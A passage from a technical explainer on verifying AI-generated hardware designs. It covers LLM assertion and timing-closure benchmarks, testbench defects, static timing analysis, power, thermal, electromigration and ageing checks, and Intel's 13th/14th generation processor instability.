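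| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 8 of 18 | 54.9% | 12.8% | 6.8% | 12.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 of 13 | 37.3% | 9.1% | 5.1% | 8.0% |

The best model detected only about one bug in nine, even though its assertions were connected to two thirds of the logic. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. However, the benchmark simplifies the task by using the correct design to discard bad assertions. A real project has no such design, so an engineer would have to investigate each failed assertion to find out whether the assertion or the RTL was wrong.

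The last two columns also show that repeated runs of the same model find many of the same bugs. If three runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had detected bugs independently at 11.7% each, together they would have found about 31%, but they found 16.3%. Some of this overlap is probably because certain bugs are easier to detect than others.

In a second test, the model sees the specification and RTL containing five bugs. Wu and colleagues report detailed results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 12 designs. On some of them, including a small encryption core, the model detected bugs better when it saw the faulty RTL than when it saw the correct RTL, perhaps because contradictions with the specification pointed to the faults. On larger designs, such as a microcontroller, it did considerably worse. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model can follow the faulty implementation instead of the specification, the risk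 that Zheng and colleagues describe.

### When the benchmark's own test is wrong

People also write tests that disagree with the request. Li, Mandell and Pan found many such mismatches while evaluating a design method that proves each step (*Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement*, 2026).

In this method, a language model first turns the written request into a contract, a set of precise conditions in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool. The model then makes one design decision at a time, and each takes effect only if Dafny can prove that it respects the contract. One example is a circuit that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b. The contract requires the greatest common divisor to stay the same throughout the calculation. The model proposes replacing a with a − b whenever a is larger, and Dafny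 proves that this meets the requirement. Starting from 12 and 8, the circuit goes to 4 and 8, then to 4 and 4, and the greatest common divisor is 4 throughout. If the model instead requires a + b to shrink at every tick, Dafny rejects the condition because a + b cannot shrink once a equals b. When the program is complete, fixed rules translate it into RTL.

The proofs guarantee that the program satisfies the contract for every input the contract allows, but not that the contract matches the request. The software therefore looks for clauses that contradict each other, and a language model translates the contract back into English and compares the translation with the original request. Li and colleagues say that engineers still have to confirm that the contract captures what was wanted.

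They evaluated the method on three benchmarks with 236 problems in total, and found 26 problems with defects that affect the verdict. Fourteen of these were among the 30 problems they used from one benchmark, ChipBench. The defects were of three kinds:

- In nine problems, the request asks for one behaviour and the testbench expects another.
- In nine, the testbench is unreliable. It may reject even the reference design, for example.
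- In eight, the request is ambiguous and the testbench accepts only one reading.

*A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) describes some of the same problems. In one request, for a frequency divider, the module is named "freq_diveven", but the testbench uses the name "freq_divbyeven". The testbench also checks for division by six, a number that isn't in the request. Another request allows a "valid" signal to appear either with the eighth bit of input or one tick later, but the testbench accepts only the later timing.

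The next table shows how many designs passed with Gemini 4 Argon as the language model. MAGE is an agent that normally uses the benchmark's testbench to debug its designs.

| Method | Sound problems passed (of 210) | Contradictory problems passed (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from the model | 200 | 1 |
| MAGE, benchmark's testbench hidden | 202 | 1 |
| Stepwise refinement | 201 | 0 |
| MAGE, testbench available | 210 | 8 |
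| Stepwise refinement, requests amended to match the testbench | 204 | 6 |

A design can pass a contradictory problem only by departing from the written request. MAGE passed eight of the nine when it could use the testbench. Stepwise refinement passed none from the original requests, but six after Li and colleagues changed the requests to agree with the testbenches. It follows the specification it receives even when that specification is wrong, so on these problems a lower score reflects a more faithful design.

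On the sound problems, the proofs didn't raise the pass rate, but they cover inputs the testbenches never try. Li and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 44.2% of AI-written designs that passed RTLLM's testbenches failed formal verification. Bhadra's audit had suggested that these testbenches let wrong designs through, and at this rate the problem appears large, though some of the designs may have failed only because of behaviour the request didn't specify.

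### Behaviour that nobody specified

People leave more out of a design request than they realise. Someone requesting a divider circuit may explain how to calculate the quotient and remainder without mentioning division by zero. The circuit still has to output something in that case, so the designer or the AI chooses the output, possibly without noticing.

Tan, Meng and Lyu (2026) measured the effect in *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL*. For each of five tasks, they generated ten designs from the same request. Each set of ten showed between four and nine different behaviours, and at most six of the ten passed the official tests. When the language model first wrote explicit rules for the missing cases, the number of behaviours fell to between one and three, and at least five of the ten passed. After one round of corrections based on counterexamples, all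 ten designs for each task behaved alike and passed.

The official tests provided a check separate from the model, which wrote both the rules and the designs. Agreement alone would not have shown that the designs were right, because the model could have made the wrong choice about division by zero and applied it ten times.

A proof can also succeed on a circuit that does more than anyone asked for. Suppose a designer reuses a block that still contains an old test mode, which makes an internal register readable at an undocumented address. Assertions that cover only the documented addresses will all pass. Someone could also add an unwanted function deliberately, and proofs about the requested functions might not reveal it.

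Engineers can narrow this gap by ruling out unwanted behavior, for example by requiring that reading any other address returns 0. Li and colleagues use contracts that list the signals a circuit may change, and their software checks that at least one clause constrains each output and register. The software also links each line of RTL to the design decision behind it, so a reviewer can look for lines that no requirement explains. Reviewers can also use proof coverage to find logic that may need explaining. In AssertLLM2, even the best model's proofs used less than a quarter of the logic, and an engineer could ask what the rest is for.

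### What independent tests cost

A team can write the specification and assertions before anyone writes RTL, then prevent the designer from changing them. This avoids the doubt left by Verkor's design proposal, which the agent kept revising. But it also forces the team to choose signal names and timing before knowing what the circuit needs, and requires someone other than the designer to approve later changes.

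Separate authors help most if they work from different sources. Spike was a good check on VerCore because Spike's developers had never seen the processor. But such references exist mainly for standard functions, so a team designing something new has to create its own. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that N independent versions used to cost about N times as much as one, but language models have made extra versions much cheaper. These versions may still share a misreading, so one engineer who has spoken to the customer could be a more useful addition than several more models. Each mismatch between versions also takes time to resolve.

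People can review the assertions instead of the RTL. In AssertLLM2, the models wrote an average of 13 to 38 usable assertions per design, far less to read than thousands of lines of code. An engineer who knows what the customer meant by "edge" could spot the wrong assertion quickly. But the reviewer must understand the customer's needs and have time to read carefully, and the list may be incomplete even if they approve every assertion on it.

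Checking tests with planted faults requires many extra simulations or proofs, and it does not measure how independent the tests are of the design. A test based on the same misreading as the edge detector would still detect an inverted output, and it could detect every planted fault while accepting the original mistake.

An engineer can instead deliberately build a second circuit that follows a different reading of "edge" and detects changes in both directions. The agent's test for the edge detector would reject this circuit, giving the engineer a reason to ask the customer what "edge" means. Li and colleagues do something similar when they ask the model to list the choices a contract leaves open and to produce five varied designs. For each ambiguous problem, at least two of the five designs behaved differently.

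## Checking that signals arrive on time

RTL simulation and formal proof usually assume that every signal settles before the next clock tick. Static timing analysis tests that assumption by adding up the delays along the circuit's paths and comparing each total with the time available. Passing this check doesn't show that the logic is right, because a circuit that meets its clock rate can still carry out the same transaction twice (*Between Spark and Silicon*, 2026).

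The analysis is called "static" because the tool does not simulate particular inputs. It needs no test programs, so it can't miss a slow path just because nobody thought to test it.

### From gate delays to slack

The tool needs the netlist and three other inputs. A library file contains delay tables for each type of gate, since a gate's delay depends on how sharply its input changes and how much load its output drives. The layout supplies the resistance and capacitance of each wire. A constraints file, usually in SDC (Synopsys Design Constraints) format, gives the clock period and lists any paths that need special treatment.

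*TAPCO-G* (2026) describes the calculation as a graph in which each link is a gate or wire with a known delay. The tool starts at the registers and works forward. Suppose a gate's two inputs change at 200 and 260 picoseconds (ps), and the gate takes 50 ps to respond to the first and 30 ps to the second. Its output can change as early as 250 ps or as late as 290 ps. The tool records both times and moves on to the next gate. A chain of 20 stages with two routes through each has over a million paths, but the tool only has to keep the earliest and latest times at each point.

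This check is fast because the tool mostly ignores the signals' values. The slowest path may require a combination of values that never occurs, but the tool will still report it as too slow. An engineer can tell the tool to skip such a path, which is safe only if that combination never occurs.

A signal must first of all arrive early enough. Engineers call this the setup condition:

t_reg + t_logic + t_setup ≤ T + s

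- t_reg is the time from a clock tick until the sending register's output changes.
- t_logic is the longest delay through the gates and wires.
- t_setup is how long the receiving register needs a steady input before its own tick.
- T is the clock period.
- s is the skew, the extra time the tick takes to reach the receiving register compared with the sending one.

Slack is the right-hand side minus the left. An illustrative path with a register delay of 40 ps, a logic delay of 590 ps, a setup time of 30 ps and no skew needs a clock period of at least 660 ps, so the fastest clock it can support is about 1.52 GHz. At 1.6 GHz, the rate Verkor requested for its VerCore processor, the period is 625 ps and the slack is −35 ps, so the signal arrives too late. At 1.48 GHz, the rate VerCore reached, the period is about 676 ps and the slack is about 16 ps, so the signal arrives on time.

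A signal can also arrive too early. At each tick, the receiving register takes in the old value while the sending register is already putting out a new one. If the new value gets there too soon, it can corrupt the old one. *ViTAD* (2025), which describes a method for repairing timing with language models, calls this a hold violation. The hold condition is:

t_reg,min + t_logic,min ≥ t_hold + s

The first two terms are now the shortest possible delays, and t_hold is how long the receiving register's old input must stay steady after the tick. Suppose two registers are almost next to each other, with a register delay of 40 ps and a wire delay of 5 ps. The new value arrives after 45 ps. If the tick reaches the receiving register 35 ps late and the hold time is 20 ps, the old value has to last until 55 ps, so the hold slack is −10 ps.

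The clock period T doesn't appear in the hold condition because both registers respond to the same tick. A company that finds a setup failure in a finished chip may be able to sell the chip at a lower clock speed, which gives the late signal more time. Slowing the clock doesn't delay a signal that arrives too early, so engineers have to fix hold failures before manufacture, typically by adding gates that only delay the signal.

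A change made to meet one condition can also violate the other. A skew of 35 ps would give the example path exactly the extra time it needs at 1.6 GHz, but the same skew caused the hold failure between the two neighbouring registers.

Reports usually summarise the results in two numbers. Worst negative slack is the slack of the signal that misses its deadline by the most, and total negative slack is the sum of the slacks at all the failing endpoints. If only two signals are late, one by 35 ps and the other by 10 ps, the worst negative slack is −35 ps and the total negative slack is −45 ps.

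### Corners and margins

The same gate is faster on some chips than on others, and its delay also changes with voltage and temperature. Engineers therefore repeat the timing analysis at several corners, each a combination of manufacturing variation, voltage and temperature. In *Evaluating AI Agents for Industrial-Level Chip Floorplanning*, the Nova-Silicon team (2026) used slow transistors, a supply of 1.08 volts and pessimistic wire delays, at both 125°C and −40°C. They analysed timing at each temperature in normal operation and in a test mode, making four scenarios.

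The team measured setup, for which slow corners are the right choice. A hold check also needs fast corners, where new values arrive soonest. Each added corner means more reports. *Timing Analysis Agent* (2025) notes that engineers get several types of report for every corner and mode, and that some of these usually contain more than 16,000 paths for an industrial design.

Corners treat the whole chip as fast or slow, but two gates on the same chip can differ in speed. To allow for this, engineers multiply the calculated delays by safety factors. In a setup check described in *OpenLayout* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the tool multiplies data delays by 1.081, delays on the clock's way to the sending register by 1.048, and delays on its way to the receiving register by 0.952. It therefore assumes that the data leaves late, travels slowly and has to meet an early deadline.

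These factors would make the illustrative path fail at 1.48 GHz. They raise its register and logic delay from 630 to 681 ps. If the clock takes 100 ps to reach each register, the two clock factors reduce the slack by nearly another 10 ps. In total, the slack falls from +16 to −45 ps, and the path would pass only if the clock were slowed to about 1.39 GHz. A timing result therefore means little unless the margins are reported with it.

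Simple margins can also be larger than necessary. Suppose a path has 16 gates whose delays vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 2 ps. Allowing three standard deviations for every gate adds 96 ps. But slow and fast gates partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the whole path is only 8 ps, and allowing three standard deviations for the path adds 24 ps. Statistical timing analysis accounts for this by using probability distributions. *Practical Timing Closure in FPGA and ASIC Designs* (2025) recommends it for final sign-off. The method needs a good estimate of how independent the variations are, because gates that all slow down together don't cancel out.

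The margins also have to cover errors in the delay tables and wire models. Without margins, the illustrative path would fail at 1.48 GHz if its real register and logic delays were 2.5% longer than predicted. Voltage drop and ageing can slow gates by more than the tables assume, so engineers check for these effects separately. Only measurements of manufactured chips can show how accurate the predictions are.

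### What a clean report can leave out

A timing tool compares delays with the deadlines in the constraints file. If a deadline is missing or wrong, the report can show no violations even though the circuit will fail.

A path may have no deadline. For example, a designer may add a circuit that divides the main clock, then forget to declare its output as a clock. The timing tool then has no clock period for the registers that run on that output, so it can't report negative setup slack for them. Timing tools can list these unconstrained paths, but someone has to request the list and read it.

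An engineer may also exclude a path by mistake. Many chips have settings that software writes once at start-up, long before any circuit uses them, so engineers often declare the paths from these settings irrelevant to timing. If a later version of the software changes a setting while the circuit is running, the exclusion is no longer valid. A path that takes 900 ps would exceed the 625 ps period of a 1.6 GHz clock by 275 ps, but it would not appear in the timing report.

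The clock definition can also be wrong. If somebody types a period of 675 ps instead of 625 ps, the tool reports 15 ps of slack on the example path, but the chip will still fail if the finished product runs it at 1.6 GHz.

Simulating the netlist with calculated delays can expose some of these mistakes, because the simulated signals arrive late. *Challenges and strategies in verification of FastRICH ASIC* (2025) reports running both this kind of simulation and ordinary RTL simulation on a chip built for a particle detector. Simulation with delays can reveal a late signal only if a test uses that signal's path and the simulated clock is set correctly.

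### Signals between unrelated clocks

Large chips often have several clocks, and some of them have no fixed timing relationship. A signal that passes between circuits running on two such clocks can change at any moment relative to the receiving clock's ticks, so the tool can't calculate a meaningful slack. Engineers normally exclude these crossings from timing analysis and check them separately.

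Sooner or later, a signal will change just as the receiving register samples it. The register's output may then hover between 0 and 1 before settling on one of them, which is called metastability. If other circuits read the output before it settles, some may treat it as 0 and others as 1.

Designers can't rule this out, but they can make it extremely rare. A standard estimate of the average time between failures is:

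e^(t/τ) / (w × f_clock × f_data)

Here t is the time available for the register to settle, τ describes how quickly it settles, w is the width of the danger period around each tick, f_clock is the frequency of the receiving clock, and f_data is how often the signal changes. Suppose w and τ are both 20 ps, the clock runs at 500 MHz, and the signal changes 50 million times a second. The register then gets a badly timed input about 500,000 times a second. If the logic after it leaves 0.4 nanoseconds (ns) for settling, the circuit fails about every 16 minutes. With 1 ns, it fails about once in 330 million years.

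Designers usually provide this time with a synchroniser, which is two registers in a row on the receiving clock with no logic between them. The first may become metastable, but it has most of a clock cycle to settle before the second reads it. *Practical Timing Closure in FPGA and ASIC Designs* warns that settling is harder to ensure in advanced processes, which have lower voltages and more variable transistors. This is a serious concern because of the exponential. If τ doubled to 40 ps in the example, 1 ns of settling time would give a failure about every 40 hours.

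A number can be misread even if each bit has its own synchroniser. When a counter goes from 3 (011) to 4 (100), all three bits change. If some cross one tick earlier than others, the receiver may briefly read 7 or 0. To prevent this, designers can use Gray code, in which only one bit changes at each step of the count, or hold the number steady until the receiver has confirmed reading it.

Tools can find missing synchronisers by tracing which clock controls each register. *Arch* (2026) describes a hardware language in which the code labels every clock signal, and the compiler rejects a direct connection between parts whose clocks have different labels. The designer has to insert one of five kinds of synchroniser, or a buffer for larger amounts of data. The compiler also checks signals that pass from one module into another.

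A check for missing synchronisers can pass a clock-domain crossing that still loses data. For example, a pulse that lasts one cycle of a 500 MHz clock is over in 2 ns, so a register on a 100 MHz clock, which samples every 10 ns, will usually miss it. Ordinary RTL simulation also doesn't model metastability. The FastRICH engineers added it to selected registers in their RTL, with a random result each time, to see how the rest of the chip responded.

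### How well AI agents meet timing targets

Timing closure means revising a design until no path has negative slack. The timing report clearly shows an agent its progress, but the agent still has to work out what to change. Design Conductor sometimes misjudged which lines of Verilog would be slow, and the ability to predict this separates good agents from poor ones in a recent benchmark.

*TicTacBench* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 small designs that missed their timing targets. The agents could rewrite the RTL, check that it was still equivalent to the original, and run a limited number of timing estimates before layout, but they could not run the full layout. Afterwards, the evaluation software laid out each design in a clean environment, with the original clock constraints, and recalculated the timing. The best agent, based on GPT-5.4, met the target on 53.3% of the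 tasks. On 23% of the tasks, no agent succeeded.

On one multiplier, only the GPT-5.4 agent succeeded. The original circuit added four numbers within a single clock cycle. The successful version added them in pairs, stored the two sums in registers, and added those in the next cycle. The worst failed attempt kept the four-way addition, and its signal arrived 1.73 ns late. In nearly half of all failures, the agent had missed a structural change of this kind.

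Wang and colleagues then wrote instructions based on the failures, such as to find the slow path in the RTL before editing anything. With these instructions, the GPT-5.4 agent gained one task, rising to 56.7%, and two weaker agents gained three and four. The instructions came from failures on the same 30 tasks, so they may help less on new designs. Newer models may do better than the ones tested.

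Scores also depend on how hard the targets are. In a pilot test, *CLOSER-Bench* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) set a target of 120 MHz for a small processor, and OpenAI's Codex agent reached 181.7 MHz. The evaluation software rebuilt the design with unmodified scripts, so the speed is unlikely to come from altered settings. The reference solution had reached only 99 MHz, which suggests the target was too easy.

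Timing estimates made before layout are much weaker evidence. *LLM-Assisted Co-Optimization of RTL and Synthesis Algorithms via Bottleneck Analysis* (2026) reports that worst slack improved by an average of 103% over 16 designs, where a 100% improvement brings a negative slack to zero. These figures come from synthesis, before the wires are laid out. Wang and colleagues found that many designs that seemed to meet their targets before layout failed afterwards.

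Slack can change considerably even late in the layout. OpenLayout uses several agents to take a netlist through commercial layout tools. Its developers report the worst slack at each stage for ten designs in a 28-nanometre process. The table shows four of the designs.

| Design | Gates and other cells | Before routing | After routing | After final optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open910 processor | 754,981 | +0.001 ns | −0.431 ns | +0.008 ns |
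| Systolic array | 41,198 | +0.003 ns | −0.312 ns | +0.002 ns |
| Ethernet controller | 35,172 | +5.470 ns | +5.530 ns | +5.530 ns |
| UART (serial port) controller | 368 | +1.590 ns | −0.445 ns | −0.090 ns |

Nine of the ten designs ended with no negative slack, and the exception was one of the smallest circuits. OpenLayout's own agents ran the tools and extracted the slack from the logs, so the result is less independent than TicTacBench's.

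The Nova-Silicon team tested agents on a much larger task. The agents had to place 99 large blocks, which filled 71% of an L-shaped chip area, without relaxing any timing constraints. The team confirmed that the constraint files were identical across the evaluations and took the slack from the tool's reports instead of the agents' claims. On paths between registers, the worst slack averaged −2.35 ns over four layouts by GPT-6 Astra and −1.23 ns over eight by Nova-Silicon's own system, whose best layout still missed the timing requirement by 0.23 ns.

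An earlier layout by human engineers scored higher on timing than either system's average. The comparison between the two AI systems is less reliable, because Nova-Silicon tested its own product on a design that was available during the product's development. Timing was also measured before the tools had built the clock network and drawn the final wires, so later steps could have increased or reduced the slack.

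Agents have also improved finished layouts for FPGAs. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, let a GPT-5.5 agent choose from nine families of approved operations, most of them small edits such as rerouting a slow wire. After each edit, fixed software recalculated the timing with the original clock and exclusions, and kept the result only if setup slack improved and no hold failures appeared. Across 35 designs, the maximum clock rate rose by 22.3% on average, compared with 9.8% for a free-form Codex agent with the same model and tools.

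The gain was much smaller on the eight designs that Lin and colleagues set aside for testing. PACT improved these by 5.7%, and a version that replaced the language model with fixed rules improved them by 5.5%. On unfamiliar designs, most of the benefit seems to come from the list of edits and the checks.

PACT assumes that its approved edits can't change what the circuit does, an assumption that would be risky for an agent with more freedom. *LATCH* (Gu, Youngman and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 16 FPGA designs at three levels of control. When the models chose from recipes written by engineers, 98.2% of attempts passed the functional check. The pass rate fell to 71.4% when they could issue individual commands, and to 17.9% when they built their own procedures. Among passing attempts, the median speed gain was only slightly higher with individual commands (3.4%) than with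 recipes (3.2%).

These results provide much less evidence about hold failures and clock crossings. TicTacBench leaves out both, partly because RTL changes can do little to fix hold failures, and PACT leaves designs with several clocks to future work. *Rethinking LLM-Based RTL Code Optimization Via Timing Logic Metamorphosis* (2025) included changes of clock domain in its tests. It found that language models could optimise complicated logic and data paths but struggled when the code contained complex timing logic.

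## Checking power, heat, wear and layout

The delays used in timing analysis can be too short if the supply voltage drops, the chip runs hot or its transistors age, so engineers check power, temperature and wear separately. They also check whether the factory can make the shapes in the layout, and whether those shapes form the intended circuit.

### Power and voltage drop

Power reaches the gates through a grid of metal wires. The wires' resistance causes a voltage loss called IR drop, which equals the current (I) times the resistance (R). A current of 1 ampere (A) through 35 milliohms loses 35 millivolts (mV), which is 5% of a 0.7-volt supply. *GIF* (2026), which describes an AI model for predicting IR drop, notes that even small drops measurably change gate delays. Designers who find a drop that exceeds the limit after routing may have to strengthen the grid or move gates, and then repeat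 the timing work.

Design tools usually assume that the voltage at every gate stays within a fixed range, such as 10% either side of the nominal value. Semiconductor Engineering's *Power Grid Analysis* explains that a power check must confirm that the voltage stays within this range and that no wire carries more current for its thickness than the factory allows. At 0.7 volts, a 10% range leaves 70 mV for all voltage losses. The grid in the example uses half of that, and the circuit board and the chip's package use some of the rest.

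Chhabria's *PDNSim* describes how an open-source tool of the same name does the calculation. The tool takes the layout with its power grid, the resistance of each metal layer, the clock frequency and, optionally, the positions of the power pins. A timing tool supplies a figure for each gate's power use. PDNSim then treats every piece of grid wire as a resistor and every gate as drawing a fixed current.

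Suppose a wire runs from a power pin to block A, which draws 0.6 A, and then on to block B, which draws 0.4 A. The first stretch has a resistance of 35 milliohms and carries the current for both blocks, so the voltage at A is 35 mV lower than at the pin. The second stretch has a resistance of 20 milliohms and carries only B's current, so the voltage drops another 8 mV, leaving B 43 mV below the pin. In a real grid, current can take many routes to each gate, so the tool has to solve for all the voltages together. It solves GV = J, where V lists the unknown voltages, J lists the currents, and G describes how easily current flows between neighbouring points. Chhabria's largest test had 15.3 million points and took about four hours.

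PDNSim reports the voltage at each gate, the worst drop and its location, and the current in each wire. It also lists wires and gates with no connection to a power pin. In one test design, the power wires of a large ready-made block didn't line up with those of the main grid, so the block received no voltage. RTL simulation and timing analysis would have missed this, because neither checks whether power reaches the block.

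Chhabria compared PDNSim with a commercial tool on 12 designs. PDNSim's worst voltage drop was higher on 11 of them, by up to a factor of two, and its highest wire current was 1.4 to 2.3 times the commercial tool's on all 12. Chhabria attributes the differences to PDNSim's simpler resistance model and to different estimates of gate power. Overestimates are on the safe side, but two tools can give very different results for the same layout.

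The result also depends on what the chip is doing. Switching usually accounts for most of a busy chip's power, which is

P = a × C × V² × f

where C is the total capacitance of the gates and wires, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency, and a the share of the capacitance that charges in an average cycle. With 20 nanofarads, 0.7 volts and 1.48 GHz, a value of 5% for a gives about 0.73 watts. That is roughly 1 A, so the drop through 35 milliohms is again about 35 mV. A program that tripled the activity would draw about 3.1 A and lose about 109 mV, well over the 70 mV allowed. The layout is the same in both cases, and a check that assumed the first program would pass it.

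If nobody supplies activity figures, the tools use default rates. AMD's *Specifying Switching Activity for Power Analysis*, a guide for its programmable chips, recommends simulating typical use, because tests of errors and corner cases don't exercise the logic in the normal way. Tests that are good at finding bugs can therefore produce poor power estimates. *Workload-Aware Early-Stage Power Delivery Network Optimization via Architectural Power Traces* (2026) proposes simulating programs before layout begins, recording how much power each part of the processor uses over time, and using those records to plan the power grid.

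Analysis based on average current can miss short bursts. *Rail analysis for SoC ASICs* (Islam, 2014) distinguishes static analysis, which uses each gate's average switching, from dynamic analysis, which follows the voltage over time and shows brief dips. If a circuit is idle for nine cycles and draws 10 A in the tenth, it draws 1 A on average, and static analysis still reports a 35 mV drop. Small capacitors on the chip can supply part of the burst, and dynamic analysis tests whether there are enough of them.

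The terms are not used uniformly, though. *AIM* (2025) uses "static" for the voltage drop caused by leakage while a chip is idle, so readers may need to check which currents a "static" figure includes. According to OpenROAD's *IR Drop Analysis*, PDNSim does only static analysis and sets the resistance outside the chip to zero unless the engineer enters a value.

### Temperature

Nearly all the electrical power a chip uses turns into heat. A thermal check accounts for the power of each part of the chip, the cooling, and how well the silicon, metal and packaging conduct heat. In the simplest version, the temperature rise is the power times a thermal resistance. If a chip gives off 20 watts through a resistance of 3 °C per watt, it becomes 60 °C hotter than the air around it, so it reaches 100 °C when the air in its enclosure is at 40 °C.

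A single figure for the whole chip hides hot spots, so thermal tools divide the chip into small cells and calculate the heat flow between neighbours. The equations have the same form as those for a power grid, with temperature in place of voltage and heat in place of current. Engineers compare the resulting temperature map with the chip's limits, then use it in the timing and wear calculations.

Heat also affects the power figure the check started from, because hot transistors leak more current. Suppose the 20-watt figure includes the leakage of a chip at 40 °C, and every extra degree adds 0.05 watts. The chip then settles about 71 °C above the air temperature instead of 60 °C. If every extra degree added a third of a watt, each degree of warming would produce enough heat to raise the temperature by another degree, and the temperature would never settle.

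A thermal check that passes is valid only for the assumed cooling and workload. A blocked fan or a hotter room can invalidate the result, and engineers may not know in advance which program will heat a given spot the most. In *Toward Accurate, Large-scale Electromigration Analysis and Optimization in Integrated Systems*, Sapatnekar (2026) points out that designing for the highest temperature is very pessimistic if the chip seldom reaches it. Sapatnekar also notes that the exact worst operating conditions are hard to find.

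### Wear in the wires

Electrons flowing through a thin wire push metal atoms along with them, a process called electromigration. The end that loses atoms comes under tension, and if the tension gets high enough, a gap opens. The gap raises the wire's resistance and can eventually break the wire. Where atoms pile up, the metal can bulge and touch a neighbouring wire. The damage is worst in the chip's power grid because current there mostly flows in one direction. In a signal wire the current keeps reversing, and the reverse flow repairs some of the damage.

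Engineers estimate the typical life of a wire, t, with Black's equation:

t = (A / j^n) × e^(E / kT)

Here j is the current density, the current divided by the wire's cross-sectional area. T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A, n and E come from fitting the equation to measurements. E is the activation energy, roughly the energy an atom needs to move. With an E of 0.9 electronvolts (eV), a rise from 100 to 110 °C cuts the expected life to about 48% of what it was at 100 °C. Doubling the current density halves the life if n is 1 and quarters it if n is 2.

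In practice, engineers start from the lifetime the product needs and the share of wires allowed to fail, then use the equation to work out the highest current density that meets both requirements. A tool calculates the current density in each wire and flags any wire above the limit. Sapatnekar explains that very short wires can be exempt, because the atoms that pile up at one end press back and can stop the drift before a gap forms.

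Engineers fit the constants by running high currents through hot wires until they fail, often within hours, because waiting for failure in normal use could take ten years. Najm, Yi and colleagues, for example, tested 19 small power grids at 350 °C. If a wire lasts 10 hours at 300 °C, Black's equation predicts that it will last about 20 years at 100 °C with the same current and an E of 0.9 eV, but less than 7 years with an E of 0.8 eV. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (Babu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2 eV for copper, so a modest error in E can make the prediction wrong by years.

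The exponent n causes a similar problem. If the test used ten times the normal current, life at the normal current should be 10 times longer than in the test when n is 1, and 100 times longer when n is 2. *Chip-Level Electromigration Reliability Evaluation with Multiple On-Die Variation Effects* (2017) reports that n is close to 1 at low current densities and rises towards 2 at high ones. Using a value of n fitted at high test currents may therefore overestimate life in normal use.

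A test of 19 samples gives a fair idea of the typical life but little information about the earliest failures, which matter more on a chip with millions of wires. Engineers usually estimate the earliest failures by assuming that the logarithm of the lifetime follows a bell curve. If the typical life is 20 years and the standard deviation of that logarithm is 0.3, one wire in a million fails within about 5 years. If the standard deviation is 0.5, one in a million fails within about 2 years.

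Even with better constants, the usual check can miss failures because it treats each stretch of wire separately. Suppose electrons flow through one stretch of wire and then through a second of the same length, which carries twice the current density. Let s be the difference in tension that the current creates between the two ends of the first stretch. On its own, the first stretch would have a peak tension of 0.5s, and the second would have 1.0s. If a gap opens at 1.1s, both pass. But if atoms can drift from the first stretch into the second, the tension at the start of the joined wire reaches 1.25s. The wire can then fail in the first stretch, which has the lower current density, and Sapatnekar notes that measurements show this happening.

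Newer models calculate the tension along the whole wire, but Sapatnekar says they have not yet moved from research into practice. Finding the true worst case for the currents has also been an open problem for years. The simple rules can also be too strict. Some count the chip as failed once any wire fails, although current in a power grid can often flow around a break. The remaining wires then carry more current and wear out faster.

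### Ageing transistors

A transistor switches on when its control voltage passes a threshold. While it is on, charge gets trapped in and around a thin insulating layer and the threshold slowly rises, an effect called bias temperature instability. Fast-moving electrons can also damage the layer, which is known as hot carrier injection. Both effects weaken the transistor and slow the circuit. The layer can also break down completely, and the transistor then stops working as a switch.

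Babu and colleagues give a formula in which the threshold shift from trapped charge grows as time to the power of 0.17. A shift of 20 mV after one year would reach about 30 mV after ten, so most of the damage comes early. Higher voltages and temperatures speed up the shift considerably. A transistor partly recovers when it switches off, so the workload matters too. By the same formula, a transistor that is on for a tenth of the time shifts a little more than half as much as one that is on for half the time.

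To check for ageing, engineers assume a voltage, a temperature and a workload, calculate how much the transistors' threshold voltage will shift over the product's life, and repeat the timing analysis with the slower transistors. A pass means signals should still arrive on time at the end of that life. A simpler method is to reserve a fixed amount of timing slack for ageing. Babu and colleagues argue that fixed margins are no longer enough for demanding products, but also find that conventional design tools still don't fully account for ageing.

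Fitted constants are again a weak point. For hot carrier damage, Babu and colleagues report time exponents typically ranging from 0.3 to 0.7 across technologies. Extrapolating a one-day test to ten years multiplies the predicted damage by about 12 with an exponent of 0.3, and by about 310 with 0.7. An engineer therefore can't safely use a constant fitted to another process.

### Intel's unstable processors

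Some of Intel's 13th and 14th generation Core desktop processors became unstable because a circuit inside them aged. According to Intel, high voltages raised the minimum voltage at which several cores could work, and this effect could accumulate over time. In *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update*, Hannaford gives Intel's explanation that part of the network that distributes the clock signal was especially vulnerable to ageing at high voltage and temperature. Ageing changed the share of each cycle for which the clock signal was on, which made the systems unstable.

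Hannaford lists four situations that could cause the damage:

- Some motherboards used power settings above Intel's guidance. Intel recommended its default settings instead.
- An algorithm let Core i9 processors run at high performance even when they were hot. Intel corrected it in June 2024.
- The microcode, the processor's built-in control code, requested high voltages too often and for too long. An update in August 2024 limited requests above 1.55 volts.
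- The microcode and the motherboard's firmware requested raised voltages, especially when the processor was idle or had little to do. Intel released a further update in September 2024.

Intel's *Link to Summary Article for Gen 13/14 K-SKU Desktop Processors* reports that tests of returned processors confirmed the incorrect voltage requests. Intel later released another update after a limited number of reports about systems that ran light tasks for days at a time, but kept its explanation of the cause.

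An ageing check could have been accurate at the voltages the circuit's designers expected and still have missed this failure, because the microcode requested higher voltages. A stress test at full load might also have missed part of it, since some of the damage occurred under light load. Intel does not describe the ageing checks it ran before release, so outsiders can't tell whether the ageing models were wrong or only the voltages they assumed. Intel's account also doesn't give the number of processors affected.

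Software updates also can't reverse the wear. Intel described the August update as a preventive measure for processors without symptoms and told customers whose systems were already unstable to contact support.

### Checking the shapes in the layout

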